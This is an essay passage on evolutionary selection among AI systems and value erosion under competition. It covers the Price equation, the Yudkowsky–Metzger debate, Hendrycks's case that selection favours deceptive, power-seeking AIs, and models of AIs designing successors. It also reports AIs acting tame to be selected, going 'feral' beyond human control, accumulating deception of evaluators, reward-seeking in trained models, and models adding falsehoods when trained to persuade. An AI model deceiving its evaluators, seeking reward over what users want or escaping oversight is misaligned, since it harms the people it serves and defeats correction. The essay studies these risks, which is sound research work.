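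A singleton could cancel this by giving every program exactly one copy, however much effort the program puts into acquiring computers. The covariance would then be zero, and the average would stay at 20%. Or it could let the ambitious programs leave more copies but reset each new copy to 20%. The covariance term would still be +0.9 percentage points, but the transmission term would be −0.9, so the average would not change.

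Resetting works only for traits that the singleton knows about and can measure. If it resets effort but overlooks a talent for persuading whoever allocates the computers, that talent can still spread. Equal copying works for every trait, because the covariance is zero when all programs leave the same number of copies. But a single program that makes unauthorized copies breaks the equality, so the singleton would need reliable control over all copying.

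The equation also shows the error in Metzger's answer about correlation. When an agent deliberately builds a successor that differs from itself, the difference appears in the transmission term. A population of designers could therefore change very quickly without selection. If some designers' successors then spread faster than others', the covariance term is no longer zero.

If the trait is fitness itself and copying is perfect, the equation becomes a version of a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher. Average fitness then rises by the variance of fitness divided by average fitness. Variance is never negative, so average fitness cannot fall. It stops rising when the variance reaches zero, which is what Yudkowsky meant by selection using up its variation.

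The Price equation holds for every population, including one in which both of its terms are zero. Determining whether selection will be strong in a particular case therefore requires estimating the terms.

### Companies and nanodevices

Yudkowsky's 2007 blog post *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* opens with Metzger's remark about gravitation. In the SL4 thread, Metzger had said that companies, societies and investment strategies all evolve without genes. Yudkowsky agreed that companies compete, sometimes die and occasionally spin off new companies, but he doubted that the new companies resemble their parents closely enough for selection to accumulate changes. Much of a company's character comes from the people who run it, and a chief executive cannot be duplicated. If a company does not resemble its great-great-grandparent, he argued, selection can accumulate changes over only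 about four generations. DNA has an error rate of about one in 100 million per base per generation, so it can accumulate changes over millions of generations.

Incompetent companies do go bankrupt, which makes the surviving ones more competent on average. Yudkowsky compared this with the absence from the night sky of stars that burned out early. The surviving stars have not evolved organs that make them burn longer, because stars do not pass their features on to other stars. Removing failures once is a much weaker process than repeatedly selecting from copies of the winners.

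Nanodevices might copy themselves too accurately for natural selection to act on them. He described a proposal to encrypt their instructions so that changing one bit scrambles the whole message. A device with an error in its instructions would then fail to build anything, so no slightly different variant would appear. Mechanical faults might still pass from one device to the next, for example if an arm that misses an atom builds another arm that misses the same atom. But he thought such a fault would rarely help. In his example, a lucky fault cuts the copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999. The faulty devices would then need about 100 million generations to double their odds, and they would run out of matter long before that.

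Yudkowsky's general point that competition alone does not produce much evolution holds up well, and Metzger had tended to treat the two as the same. The nanodevice example is less convincing because Yudkowsky picked a tiny advantage. A single fault that removed a limit on copying would matter far more, and the same objection applies to his logarithm reply. Encryption also protects only the instructions, so it does not affect what an intelligent agent learns after it is built.

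AI systems are a mixture of these cases. A trained model is a file, and anyone who has it can copy it perfectly. But when a company makes a new model, it usually trains new weights and carries over methods, data and some of the staff, much as a company does with a spin-off. So inheritance is very reliable among copies, which hardly differ, and much looser between successive models, which differ a lot. Selection needs both inheritance and differences. Agents would supply both if they kept long memories and people copied them with those memories intact.

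### Hendrycks on competition among developers

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made the fullest modern case that selection will act on AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that AI development already meets Lewontin's conditions. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry 2025) gives examples: there are many different language models, they form lineages such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and market competition weeds out the weaker ones.

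Hendrycks then argued that selection of this kind favours selfish AIs. He expected competing companies and governments to adopt the most effective agents available and hand over more and more decisions to them. He thought those agents would be "deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints", since scruples slow an agent down. Altruism evolves in nature mainly among relatives or animals that can return favours, and Hendrycks doubted that either condition would protect humans from AIs that far surpass them. Computers can also copy AIs much faster than animals reproduce, so this could happen quickly.

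This argument concerns external selection in a multipolar world, so it has little bearing on an agency that has already won. It is relevant to the singleton mainly because it suggests what kind of AI would win.

The claim that competition would make AIs selfish also needs qualifying. Competition among developers would tend to eliminate AIs that cheat their owners, because owners have every reason to replace them, but it would tend to reward AIs that cheat other people on their owners' behalf, since these may be excellent products.

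### Dogs, cattle and other domesticated things

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that this tells us much. They borrow Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian space", which arranges evolving populations by how closely they resemble the textbook case. A population is more Darwinian if, for example, copying is accurate but not perfect, small changes have small effects, and success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck.

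AI development differs from textbook natural selection in several ways. Engineers borrow ideas from rival companies, so the lineages of AI systems mix. Engineers also make large changes at once, while evolution mostly proceeds by small ones. The difference that matters most to Boudry and Friederich is that intelligent people decide which systems to build, release and withdraw.

Selection by a breeder who picks the gentlest puppies meets Lewontin's conditions just as well as selection by a harsh winter. Boudry and Friederich think that Hendrycks uses this broad sense of "natural selection" to establish that AIs will evolve, and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection. Under domestication, the traits that evolve depend on what the breeder wants. Dogs have evolved under human control for thousands of years, and breeders have made many of them meek and obedient by killing aggressive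 dogs or stopping them from breeding.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks selection must produce selfishness. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that it doesn't show that AI will be safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AIs to kill. Both would count as domesticated, because the test is whether humans control their reproduction.

Domestication is awkward evidence, partly because it leaves many of an animal's instincts intact. Boudry himself notes that cattle and pigs still resist slaughter after thousands of years of breeding. He hopes AI can avoid this problem because nothing bred a survival instinct into it. That may be true of the hardware, but language models learn from enormous amounts of writing by people who wanted to stay alive, and they may pick up that desire from it.

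Breeders also change traits unintentionally. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) quotes Darwin's warning that anyone who keeps selecting for one peculiarity will almost certainly alter other parts of the animal too. In the Price equation, a trait can covary positively with fitness simply because it tends to occur alongside whatever the breeder is selecting.

AI companies choose which traits to breed into their systems, but they also compete with each other. If one company breeds for caution and loses its customers to a company that breeds for results, selection is acting on the companies, whatever either of them intended. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power both became much safer in competitive industries. Passengers want safe flights, regulators set standards, and an airline with a bad record can fail, as Pan Am did after the Lockerbie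 bombing exposed its poor security.

The examples do show that competition can reward safety. But a plane crash harms the airline's own customers, while an AI that harms strangers may not put off its buyers in the same way, so AI safety would depend much more on regulators. Boudry and Friederich also concede that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor because it has so many uses and its designers don't fully understand how it works. They reply that breeders didn't understand genetics either and still usually got what they selected for, although potato breeders occasionally got poisonous potatoes.

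Unlike a dog, an advanced AI might also work out what its designers are looking for and act tame to be selected. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI with such a plan must already be selfish, so the plan cannot explain where the selfishness came from. They allow that deception might instead build up gradually over many generations without the designers correcting it, but they have seen no compelling reason to expect this.

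They agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AIs "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing time. Blind selection could then take over, and the results could be very dangerous. But they add that escaped AIs would not have to evolve blindly, because a superintelligent AI could plan its own successors. They ask why it would submit to a "bumbling process of blind and unguided evolution".

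Yudkowsky had given much the same answer to Leitl, and it works best for a singleton. A company that breeds cautiously may lose to one that doesn't, but a singleton has no rivals, so it could breed for whatever it likes. The answer works less well for several superintelligences at once. Each might plan its own successors with great care, but the ones whose plans led to faster growth would still end up with more of the resources, because their separate plans would not control the competition as a whole.

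### AIs that design their successors

Boudry and Friederich wrote that GPT-4 was not bringing about GPT-5 on its own. But by April 2026, Harris was writing that AIs play a "substantial and increasing role" in designing the next generation. With his model, he tries to describe what evolution would look like if AIs did all of this design work themselves.

In biology, mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, but an AI might design a successor that has almost nothing in common with it. Harris therefore pictures the possible programs as an infinite tree, where each program branches to the successors it might design and each branch has a probability. The process never returns to an earlier program. Humans do not control which successors a program proposes, but they decide how much computing power its descendants get, and that amount is the program's fitness.

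The model's first result is that fitness need not rise. If every program designs exactly one successor, and each successor is slightly worse than its parent, there is never a better alternative to select, so fitness can fall to zero. The arithmetic of small advantages applies only if a fitter variant appears, and in this model that depends on what the programs design.

A program's own fitness is also a poor guide to how its line will do in the long run. Harris measures long-run success with a "lineage exponent". If Z(s) is the total number of a program's descendants after s generations, the exponent is the value that Z(s)^(1/s) approaches as s grows, which is the average growth factor per generation. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and descendants with 1.1. A's line is three times as large at first, but B's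 overtakes it after 13 generations, and A's share then shrinks towards zero. So a variant that grabs resources today could lose to one that designs better successors.

No descendant can have a higher exponent than its ancestor, because the ancestor's exponent already reflects its best line of descent. If all the exponents exist, any branch with a lower exponent than the original program eventually becomes a negligible share of the population, even if it has many descendants for a while.

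Biology has a related effect that Harris calls "survival of the flattest". If mutations are frequent, a type with very high fitness can lose to a less fit one whose mutants are nearly as good as it is, because most of the fitter type's offspring are much less fit than their parent. In his formula for ten traits, a fitness peak as wide as the typical mutation is large gives long-run growth of less than 1% of the peak's height. A peak ten times as wide gives about 61%, so it can beat a narrow peak dozens of times higher. A fast-growing variant inside a singleton would therefore also have to copy itself reliably, or happen to have a design that tolerates copying errors.

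To guarantee that fitness rises, Harris adds a condition he calls η-locking. Every program must have at least a fixed probability η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and only makes exact copies. If there is also an upper limit to the fitness programs can reach, average fitness converges on that limit, and nearly all the population ends up close to it.

Suppose η is 1%. Even a very fit unlocked program then loses at least 1% of its descendants to the locked lines in each generation, so its unlocked descendants cannot keep growing faster than 99% of the maximum rate. A locked program with 99.5% of the maximum fitness loses none of its descendants this way, so its copies eventually outnumber the unlocked ones.

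A weaker condition, η-preservation, requires each program to have a probability of at least η of designing a successor as fit as itself. Long-run growth is then at least η times the maximum fitness. If η is 1%, this guarantees only 1% of the maximum, and average fitness may keep rising and falling forever.

The locking theorem bears on the dispute about singletons because the locked copies take over. Leitl had imagined an ecology that never stops producing new kinds of inhabitant. In Harris's model, with locking and a limit on fitness, almost every program ends up as an exact copy of an earlier one. Without the limit this can fail, since a new program may always appear that outgrows everything locked in earlier, and a large part of the population may have very low fitness at any given time. Physics probably limits how fast anything can copy itself, though evolution might take a very long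 time to get near that limit.

A program can have high fitness without being useful to people. Harris shows that if the average usefulness of programs at each level of fitness is bounded and varies smoothly with fitness, then expected usefulness converges on its value at maximum fitness, which could be high or low. If one bad program is enough to cause a catastrophe, the theorem does not rule out a catastrophe, because even a tiny remaining share of bad programs might include that one.

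He then supposes that fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate the AIs. A program can have any combination of the two, and its successors inherit them independently. Under locking, evolution drives both to their maximum, even if deception contributes very little, since any gain from it adds to the total. This is a reason of the sort that Boudry and Friederich had not found. Deception can build up over many generations without any AI starting out selfish, as long as the evaluators keep rewarding it.

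The result depends on the evaluators never noticing the deception. If they detected it and cut off computing power to the programs responsible, deception would lower fitness except when they missed it. Harris suggests basing fitness on objective tests instead of human judgment, which would remove the advantage of fooling people. Programs might still find ways to cheat on the tests.

Harris acknowledges that his model leaves out several things. His AIs don't communicate, form coalitions or respond to one another's behaviour, and they can't combine parts of two programs, as real engineers routinely do. The most important omission for the evolutionary objection is that programs can't take computing power for themselves, because humans allocate all of it. The model therefore describes AI under human control, while the objection is mostly about AI that has escaped control or never had an owner.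 A singleton that kept firm control of its computers would be in the position of Harris's humans. It could stop selection by giving every program the same fitness, but it would then lose the benefit of favouring the better programs.

### Selection inside a training run

Something very like selection already happens when a company trains a single model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers to a problem, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The possible answers can be treated as a population in which some become more common after every update. Soubki and colleagues derived that the average level of any trait in the answers changes according to the Price equation, where an answer's fitness is its new probability divided by its old one.

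If the trait is a property of the text, the transmission term is zero, because a flattering answer is flattering whichever version of the model writes it. All the change then comes from the covariance. A trait that nobody rewards will spread if it tends to appear in the answers that score well, which Soubki and colleagues call "trait hitchhiking".

The researchers tested the idea by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint, supposedly from another person, and they varied how often the hints were right, from 10% to 90% of the time. The grader rewarded correct answers and ignored whether the model followed the hint. After 100 updates, the researchers gave each model questions with wrong hints. Models trained on hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. The running total of the Price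 equation's estimates closely matched the change the researchers measured.

This is a very simple case of domestication going wrong. The trainers had complete control over reproduction and selected for correct arithmetic, but they got a model that treats whatever it is told as true. The model was tiny and had an easy shortcut available, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger models. But the same thing can happen whenever another trait covaries with the one being selected, and trainers can't check every trait that might. A singleton that trained its own subordinates this way would have the same problem. Freezing them after training would stop this kind of selection, but it would also stop them from improving.

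*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses the more general question of why some traits become more common in training. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures are responsible, so that developers can deal with the cause of a bad trait instead of its symptoms. Van der Weij and colleagues tested the framework on several training set-ups. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as trying to work out what the grader will reward.

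*Physics of RL*, a post about a mathematical toy model, similarly concludes that sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first. As a rough illustration, suppose training consists of 1,000 updates spread evenly over 20 kinds of task, and each update multiplies the odds of any strategy that helped by 1.01. The odds of a habit that helps with only one kind of task are multiplied 50 times and rise by a factor of about 1.6, while the odds of a strategy that helps with every kind are multiplied 1,000 times and rise by a factor of about 21,000. Real training is messier, and the calculation assumes that the general strategy helps as much on each task as the specialized habit does on its one kind of task.

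The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that later versions of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, were more likely to do what the grader rewarded when they had learned that this differed from what users or developers wanted. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This is some evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seekers, though one failed replication on another model doesn't overturn the o3 result.

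## Value erosion: what competition might do if no singleton forms

Leitl and Metzger thought that selection would continue, and concluded that no singleton would last. Bostrom shared their worry that selection might continue, but saw it as a reason to want a singleton. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he argued that unchecked competition among advanced agents might gradually eliminate everything people care about, even as the agents became more intelligent and more complex. Writers on AI now call this value erosion. Bostrom had circulated a draft of the paper in May 2001, between the quarrel on the Extropians list and the one on SL4.

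A good reason for wanting a singleton is not evidence that one could last, so Bostrom's argument for a singleton has to be judged separately from the objection that selection would break up any singleton. If the objection is right, his problem is worse than he thought, because his remedy won't work. This section is about whether competition would do as much damage as he suggests.

Bostrom argued against what he called the Panglossian view, after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. On this view, evolution has led from simple replicators to creatures with language and reason, so we can trust it to keep going in a good direction. He replied that we would see the same record of success even if success were very rare. Even if life died out before producing intelligent observers on 99.9% of the planets where it started, every observer would live on one of the other planets and look back on billions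 of years of progress. Bostrom thought we have no strong reason to believe either that the future will go badly or that it won't, and he described two ways it could go badly.

### Outsourced minds and endless work

In Bostrom's first scenario, people upload themselves and make many copies. Engineers then learn to separate the parts of a mind, such as the part that does arithmetic or the part that puts thoughts into words, and to connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that follow a common standard are more valuable because they work with more of the other parts, so a market in standard parts develops. An upload can then do its own arithmetic or rent a better version. Later it has the same choice about language, and eventually about running its own life, which it could leave to a module that reads its goals and manages its assets. Uploads that insist on doing everything themselves may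 enjoy it, but they are less efficient, and over time the others outcompete them.

Every step might look sensible to the upload that takes it, but no conscious being may be left at the end. Bostrom compared the resulting systems to corporations, which are complex and often effective, though most people don't think they have feelings beyond those of their staff. A world full of such systems could be enormously rich with nobody to enjoy it, which he later called a "Disneyland with no children". He did not object to machines replacing biological humans, provided that the machines were conscious and their welfare mattered.

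The scenario assumes that minds work better when split into modules, and that the efficient systems would not be conscious. Bostrom admitted that the first assumption might be false, since a mathematics module may have to fit a particular language module, and both may have to fit the module in charge. If so, the most efficient unit could be about the size of a human mind. Without a settled theory of consciousness, nobody can rule out the second assumption or show that it is likely.

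His second scenario, which assumes less, is that the agents stay conscious but stop doing anything for its own sake. People value humour, love, games, art, friendship and sport, and the inclination to pursue them was useful to our ancestors. In future, the most competitive activity may instead be "non-stop high-intensity drudgery" aimed at improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output, and agents that took time off would fall behind those that didn't.

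Hard work needn't be miserable, though. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, suggests that digital minds might evolve to take more joy in their jobs, or to be more afraid of doing them badly. Selection would favour whichever made them more productive. A world of workers who love their work would still lack most of what Bostrom listed, but would be much better than a world of frightened ones. We can't tell from the argument from competition which to expect.

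### Why the present may be a poor guide

Bostrom thought that people today are in an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that in present circumstances our desires don't lead us to leave as many descendants as possible. A man who wanted to do that would donate to every sperm bank that would accept him. Few men do, because evolution gave people a desire for sex and a fondness for children rather than an abstract desire for descendants. Contraception now lets people have sex without reproducing.

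If technology and society stopped changing, selection would probably close this gap. People might evolve a direct desire for descendants, or a strong dislike of birth control. Culture could close it sooner. Bostrom's example is the Hutterites, a religious community that rejects birth control and whose women had nine children on average.

We are prosperous partly because the economy has grown faster than the population, which lets average income rise. Human populations grow slowly because people want few children and take many years to raise them. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and each copy would already be an adult. Even if the economy doubled every year, average income would fall by a factor of about 2,000 in a year if the number of uploads doubled every month, because 4,096 times as many uploads would share twice the output. In practice, copying would slow down sooner,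 once most uploads could no longer afford it. Settling space wouldn't solve the problem, because the volume that colonists can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and a population that keeps doubling eventually outgrows that.

The economist Thomas Malthus described this situation, in which population grows until most people have barely enough to live on. It makes both of Bostrom's scenarios more plausible, because an agent that is barely getting by has no resources left for things it merely enjoys. The situation arises only if nobody limits copying.

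Assadi adds another reason not to generalize from the present. Many practices that seem to put countries at a disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, have survived competition. But technology has been changing so quickly that an institution suited to one period may be obsolete before it has had time to spread. If technology eventually stopped changing, competition would have as long as it needed to spread whatever worked best.

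The disequilibrium does not explain why people dance or write poetry, since our ancestors had apparently useless pastimes long before contraception. Bostrom mentioned the theory that such behaviour is a signal. Only a healthy peacock can maintain an extravagant tail, so the tail is good evidence of health, and a talent for poetry might similarly be evidence of a healthy brain. If this is right, play and art might survive because agents would still need to impress each other.

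Bostrom was doubtful. Much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads that copy themselves don't need. They could also have an auditor certify their abilities instead of relying on display, much as a bank checks a borrower's accounts. Even if costly display survived, it might be worthless in itself, unlike poetry. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed for prestige by publicly destroying their own wealth.

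### Two senses of "outcompeted"

Bostrom used the term "eudaemonic", from a Greek word for flourishing, for agents that keep consciousness and activities worth having for their own sake. Others could outcompete them in two senses. They might lose their resources and die out, or they might survive, perhaps with no fall in their numbers, while their share of the world's population and wealth shrank towards zero.

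The second outcome can seem surprisingly pleasant to those living through it. Suppose that eudaemonic agents start with 99% of all wealth and spend enough on enjoying themselves that their wealth grows by 2% a year, while everyone else's grows by 3%. After about 940 years they have only 1% of the total, but they are more than 100 million times richer than when they started. Growth like that can't go on forever, and once it stops, the others can gain only at someone's expense.

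Bostrom regarded even the second outcome as a disaster, because the competitors would use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. Someone who cares more about whether good lives continue than about how much of the universe they fill might be content with the 1%. Bostrom himself allowed that agents without worthwhile experiences could be a benefit overall if they increased the total resources enough. But he doubted that the eudaemonic agents could keep their property for long next to much more productive neighbours.

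Bostrom gave three reasons why a free market might not solve the problem. The argument for the market is that people who value art and leisure can spend their money on them, and we don't usually think that governments have to tax investment to make people enjoy themselves.

The first is that property rights may not hold. Powerful competitors could rob the eudaemonic agents in a coup, or persuade governments to pass laws that had the same effect more slowly. The eudaemonic agents could also rob their competitors, but he expected the more productive side to come out ahead. Even perfect enforcement would not cover the parts of space that nobody owns yet, which would go to whoever arrived first.

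The second reason is that values may drift. Eudaemonic agents might change their minds, or have successors who don't share their interests. If one in a thousand switched in each generation and none switched back, half would have switched after 693 generations. For agents that copied themselves daily, that is less than two years. Equal numbers switching the other way would cancel the loss, but nothing guarantees that this would happen.

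The third is that the survival of eudaemonic agents is a public good, so people can benefit from it without paying. Suppose a million people would each pay $100 to be sure that such agents exist in the distant future, and ensuring this would cost $10 million, or $10 each. They should all pay. But if each $10 buys only a millionth of that security, it is worth a hundredth of a cent to the giver, so a self-interested person keeps the money.

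Better courts would help with theft, and the free-rider problem disappears if enough people are willing to give without a personal return, as many donors are today. Drift is harder to deal with because it involves neither crime nor selfishness. It could also happen inside a singleton, where it would be a form of internal selection if the agents that switch also spread faster. Bostrom proposed taxing and subsidizing different kinds of agent so that the eudaemonic ones remained fit, but he thought only a singleton could keep this up.

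### The spread of farming

Bostrom's scenarios are about minds that don't exist yet, but Assadi gives a historical case. He defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction "that almost no one would have chosen". The definition leaves open whether the result is good or bad. It excludes both competition that somebody set up on purpose, such as elections, and compromises that leave everyone slightly dissatisfied.

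His example is the change from hunting and gathering to farming. Farming produces more food from the same land, so farming societies could support more people and tended to win when growing populations fought over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming, or die. After thousands of years, nearly everyone was a farmer. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than the people they displaced. The geographer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi objects that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity. A band that saw the drawbacks and refused to farm might have stayed healthier, but it would probably have lost its land.

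This is good evidence that competition can make most people's lives worse for a very long time, but weaker evidence for the complete loss of value that Bostrom feared. Farmers still sang, joked and loved their children, because competition had changed how people lived without greatly changing how their minds worked. Digital minds would not have that protection if their owners, or the minds themselves, could edit out any trait that didn't help them compete. Farming also made possible the cities, science and medicine that most of us would be sorry to lose, and nobody chose those in advance either.

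Assadi describes two ways in which competition could determine the long-term future. Technology might stop advancing, so that the most competitive practices stay dominant indefinitely. Or competition might change what the actors want. In the second case, stopping the competition later would not undo the damage, because those who stopped it would already have the values it had produced. A singleton that forms after a long period of competition might therefore preserve those values rather than correct them.

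### From Moloch to value erosion

The idea reached a wider audience in the 2010s. *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) used another result from Spiegelman's work on RNA. In the test tube, viral RNA no longer had to infect anything, so shorter molecules, which were quicker to copy, outcompeted the original, and the RNA lost most of its length. The essay suggested that technology could do the same to people by removing the constraints that once made parts of human nature useful, so that anyone who kept those parts would lose to people who got rid of them.

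Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, generalized this in his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch", named after an ancient god to whom people were said to sacrifice their children. His examples include arms races, cancer, and countries that cut taxes to attract business. In his account, quoted on the forum LessWrong, people competing for one thing get a chance to do better by sacrificing something else. "Those who take it prosper. Those who don't take it die out." Eventually everyone has made the sacrifice, and their relative positions are about the same as before, but they are all worse off.

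One of Alexander's examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month. With 1,000 farms polluting, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, so if everyone runs one, everyone earns $700. But a farmer who switches his filter off earns $999, while the others earn $699. Every farmer has the same incentive to do this, and if they all do, they all earn nothing again.

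The fish farmers fill the lake with waste because they respond to an incentive. Alexander's account also covers selection, but an incentive can work without any farmer reproducing or going bankrupt. This difference affects Yudkowsky's reply to Metzger. Yudkowsky could argue that a few long-lived superintelligences would not meet the conditions for natural selection, since they would rarely die or leave varied offspring. But value erosion could still happen without selection if each superintelligence, like the fish farmers, gave up something it values because the others might do so first.

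Alexander named several things that had held this process back, including spare resources, physical limits on what people can sacrifice, and the fact that businesses usually have to please customers. He expected technology to weaken these protections. He thought coordination might still work, and he ultimately wanted a singleton, a superintelligent "Gardener" over the entire universe that would optimize for human values.

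He later made a case for less competition. *Studies On Slack* considers an eye that is useless until all its parts are in place. If competition is fierce, animals with half an eye die out because they have spent resources on something that doesn't work yet, so nothing ever evolves a whole one. With no competition at all, eyes would not spread either. Eyes evolve best under moderate competition. Perhaps, then, the most ruthless competitors would not win in the long run. But this argument defends leisure only if it eventually brings a competitive advantage.

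The political scientist Allan Dafoe gave the problem its present name, value erosion. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) started from the familiar worry that developers in an AI race will neglect safety because being careful slows them down. He pointed out that intense competition gives people a reason to sacrifice any human value that conflicts with competitive performance, not just safety. He tentatively offered privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly as present-day examples. In the long run, he thought, the countries, companies or AIs that spread might lock in bad values for a very long time. The term is slightly older than the essay, since EA Forum's *Value erosion* lists a July 2019 item by Dafoe whose title uses it.

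Dafoe's version is easier to test than Bostrom's because it applies to one value at a time. If a value doesn't conflict with performance, there is no reason to expect it to erode. For example, honesty may help a shop that depends on regular customers but not one that sells to tourists. Dafoe later told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, that once one group has gained an advantage, the others must adopt its methods or lose their resources to it.

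### Language models that compete for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, which they named after Alexander's essay, El and Zou (2025) tested whether honesty conflicts with performance when language models compete to persuade. They used two fairly small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three tasks: writing sales pitches for electronics from Amazon's product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of real candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

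GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people, each with a different biography. For each product, candidate or article, the model in training wrote two versions, and the simulated people gave their thoughts on both and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the version most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that had led to that version. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's thoughts. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

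Afterwards the trained models competed against their untrained versions, where 50% of the votes would be a tie. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for false or harmful content. These are the results for the second method, with a "gain" of 5 points meaning that the trained model won 55% of the time:

| Model and job | Gain in points | What the check looked for | Before training | After training |
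|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, sales | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also became more common in both models. Some of the falsehoods were small. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone, and one post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

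The paper's best-known figures make the effect sound larger than it was. El and Zou's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The 14% rise started from a very low base and amounts to three or four extra misleading pitches among 1,024. The two figures also come from different training methods, and the one that gained 6.3 points raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The abstract's social media figures do come from the same method, and disinformation there nearly tripled, from about 17 posts to 49. But with Llama, disinformation on social media fell by more than a quarter while the model became more popular.

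El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. Misrepresentation in sales rose again, by 18% on average, and so did populism in elections, by 19%. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. So competition for approval fairly reliably increased some kinds of bad behaviour, but increased others only with certain audiences.

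El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions by Llama, and people chose the trained version's description 520 times out of 925 (56.2%). This confirms that the models had learned to persuade humans and not just other models. It doesn't show that people would keep buying from a seller that misled them. The simulated customers never received the product, so they couldn't discover that the case wasn't silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might notice fabrications and punish them.

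Although the experiment was short, it has the structure Alexander described. The gains were all relative to an untrained rival. If both sellers train their models the same way, each goes back to winning half the time, but the additional falsehoods remain.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about the long run. If every round of training raised the odds of a misleading pitch as much as Llama's one round did, more than half of the pitches would be misleading after about 28 rounds. But El and Zou ran only one round, and customers, courts and competitors would have plenty of time to react during the other 27. The simulation also had no businesses, so it couldn't show whether honest sellers would be driven out. The experiment supports Dafoe's claim that competition can wear away a value that conflicts with performance, but an experiment of this kind can't show whether that would continue until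 nothing was left.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) brought the argument closer to the present in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their version does not require uploads, or even an AI that wants power. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more, though it is less visible, that these systems have always needed people to run them.

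In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Businesses provide what people want because people have money, and most people have money because their work is useful. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, a company that kept humans in charge would fall behind one that didn't, and wages would stop giving people a say in what the economy produces.

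States have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gave rulers a reason to educate their subjects and grant them rights. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can neglect them more easily. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies and used machines as police might be in a similar position. Norway was a democracy before it found its large oil reserves and remains one, which suggests that good institutions can survive the loss of this incentive, at least for some decades.

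Their account of culture is explicitly evolutionary. Ideas compete to spread, and some spread even though they harm the people who hold them. The harm has been limited because an ideology that destroyed its followers would disappear with them, much as mutant particles that overrun a mould die with it. If AI systems could keep an ideology going without human followers, that limit would no longer apply.

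These systems can also weaken each other. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and gives everybody an income. This makes up for lost wages, but people then depend on the government for their living, and it no longer needs their taxes. The companies also have money to spend on changing the law.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people remain comfortable but have less and less influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't get what they need to live. This is close to Bostrom's two senses of "outcompeted", applied to ordinary humans. Like Bostrom, they doubt that relative disempowerment would be safe. They cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital does not preserve power when technology is changing quickly. His example is the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a very strong position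 but lost its power to entrepreneurs.

The argument assumes that AI will keep improving until it can replace people almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped short of replacing most human labour, institutions would still need people and much of the pressure would ease.

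The argument is also a problem for the view that a singleton would cure value erosion. Competition explains why companies and states would hurry to replace people, and a singleton could remove that pressure. But a world government with machine workers and machine police would not need its citizens either. It would need some other reason to care about them, such as a constitution it could not change or an AI that really did share their values.

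### Whether competition would destroy what people value

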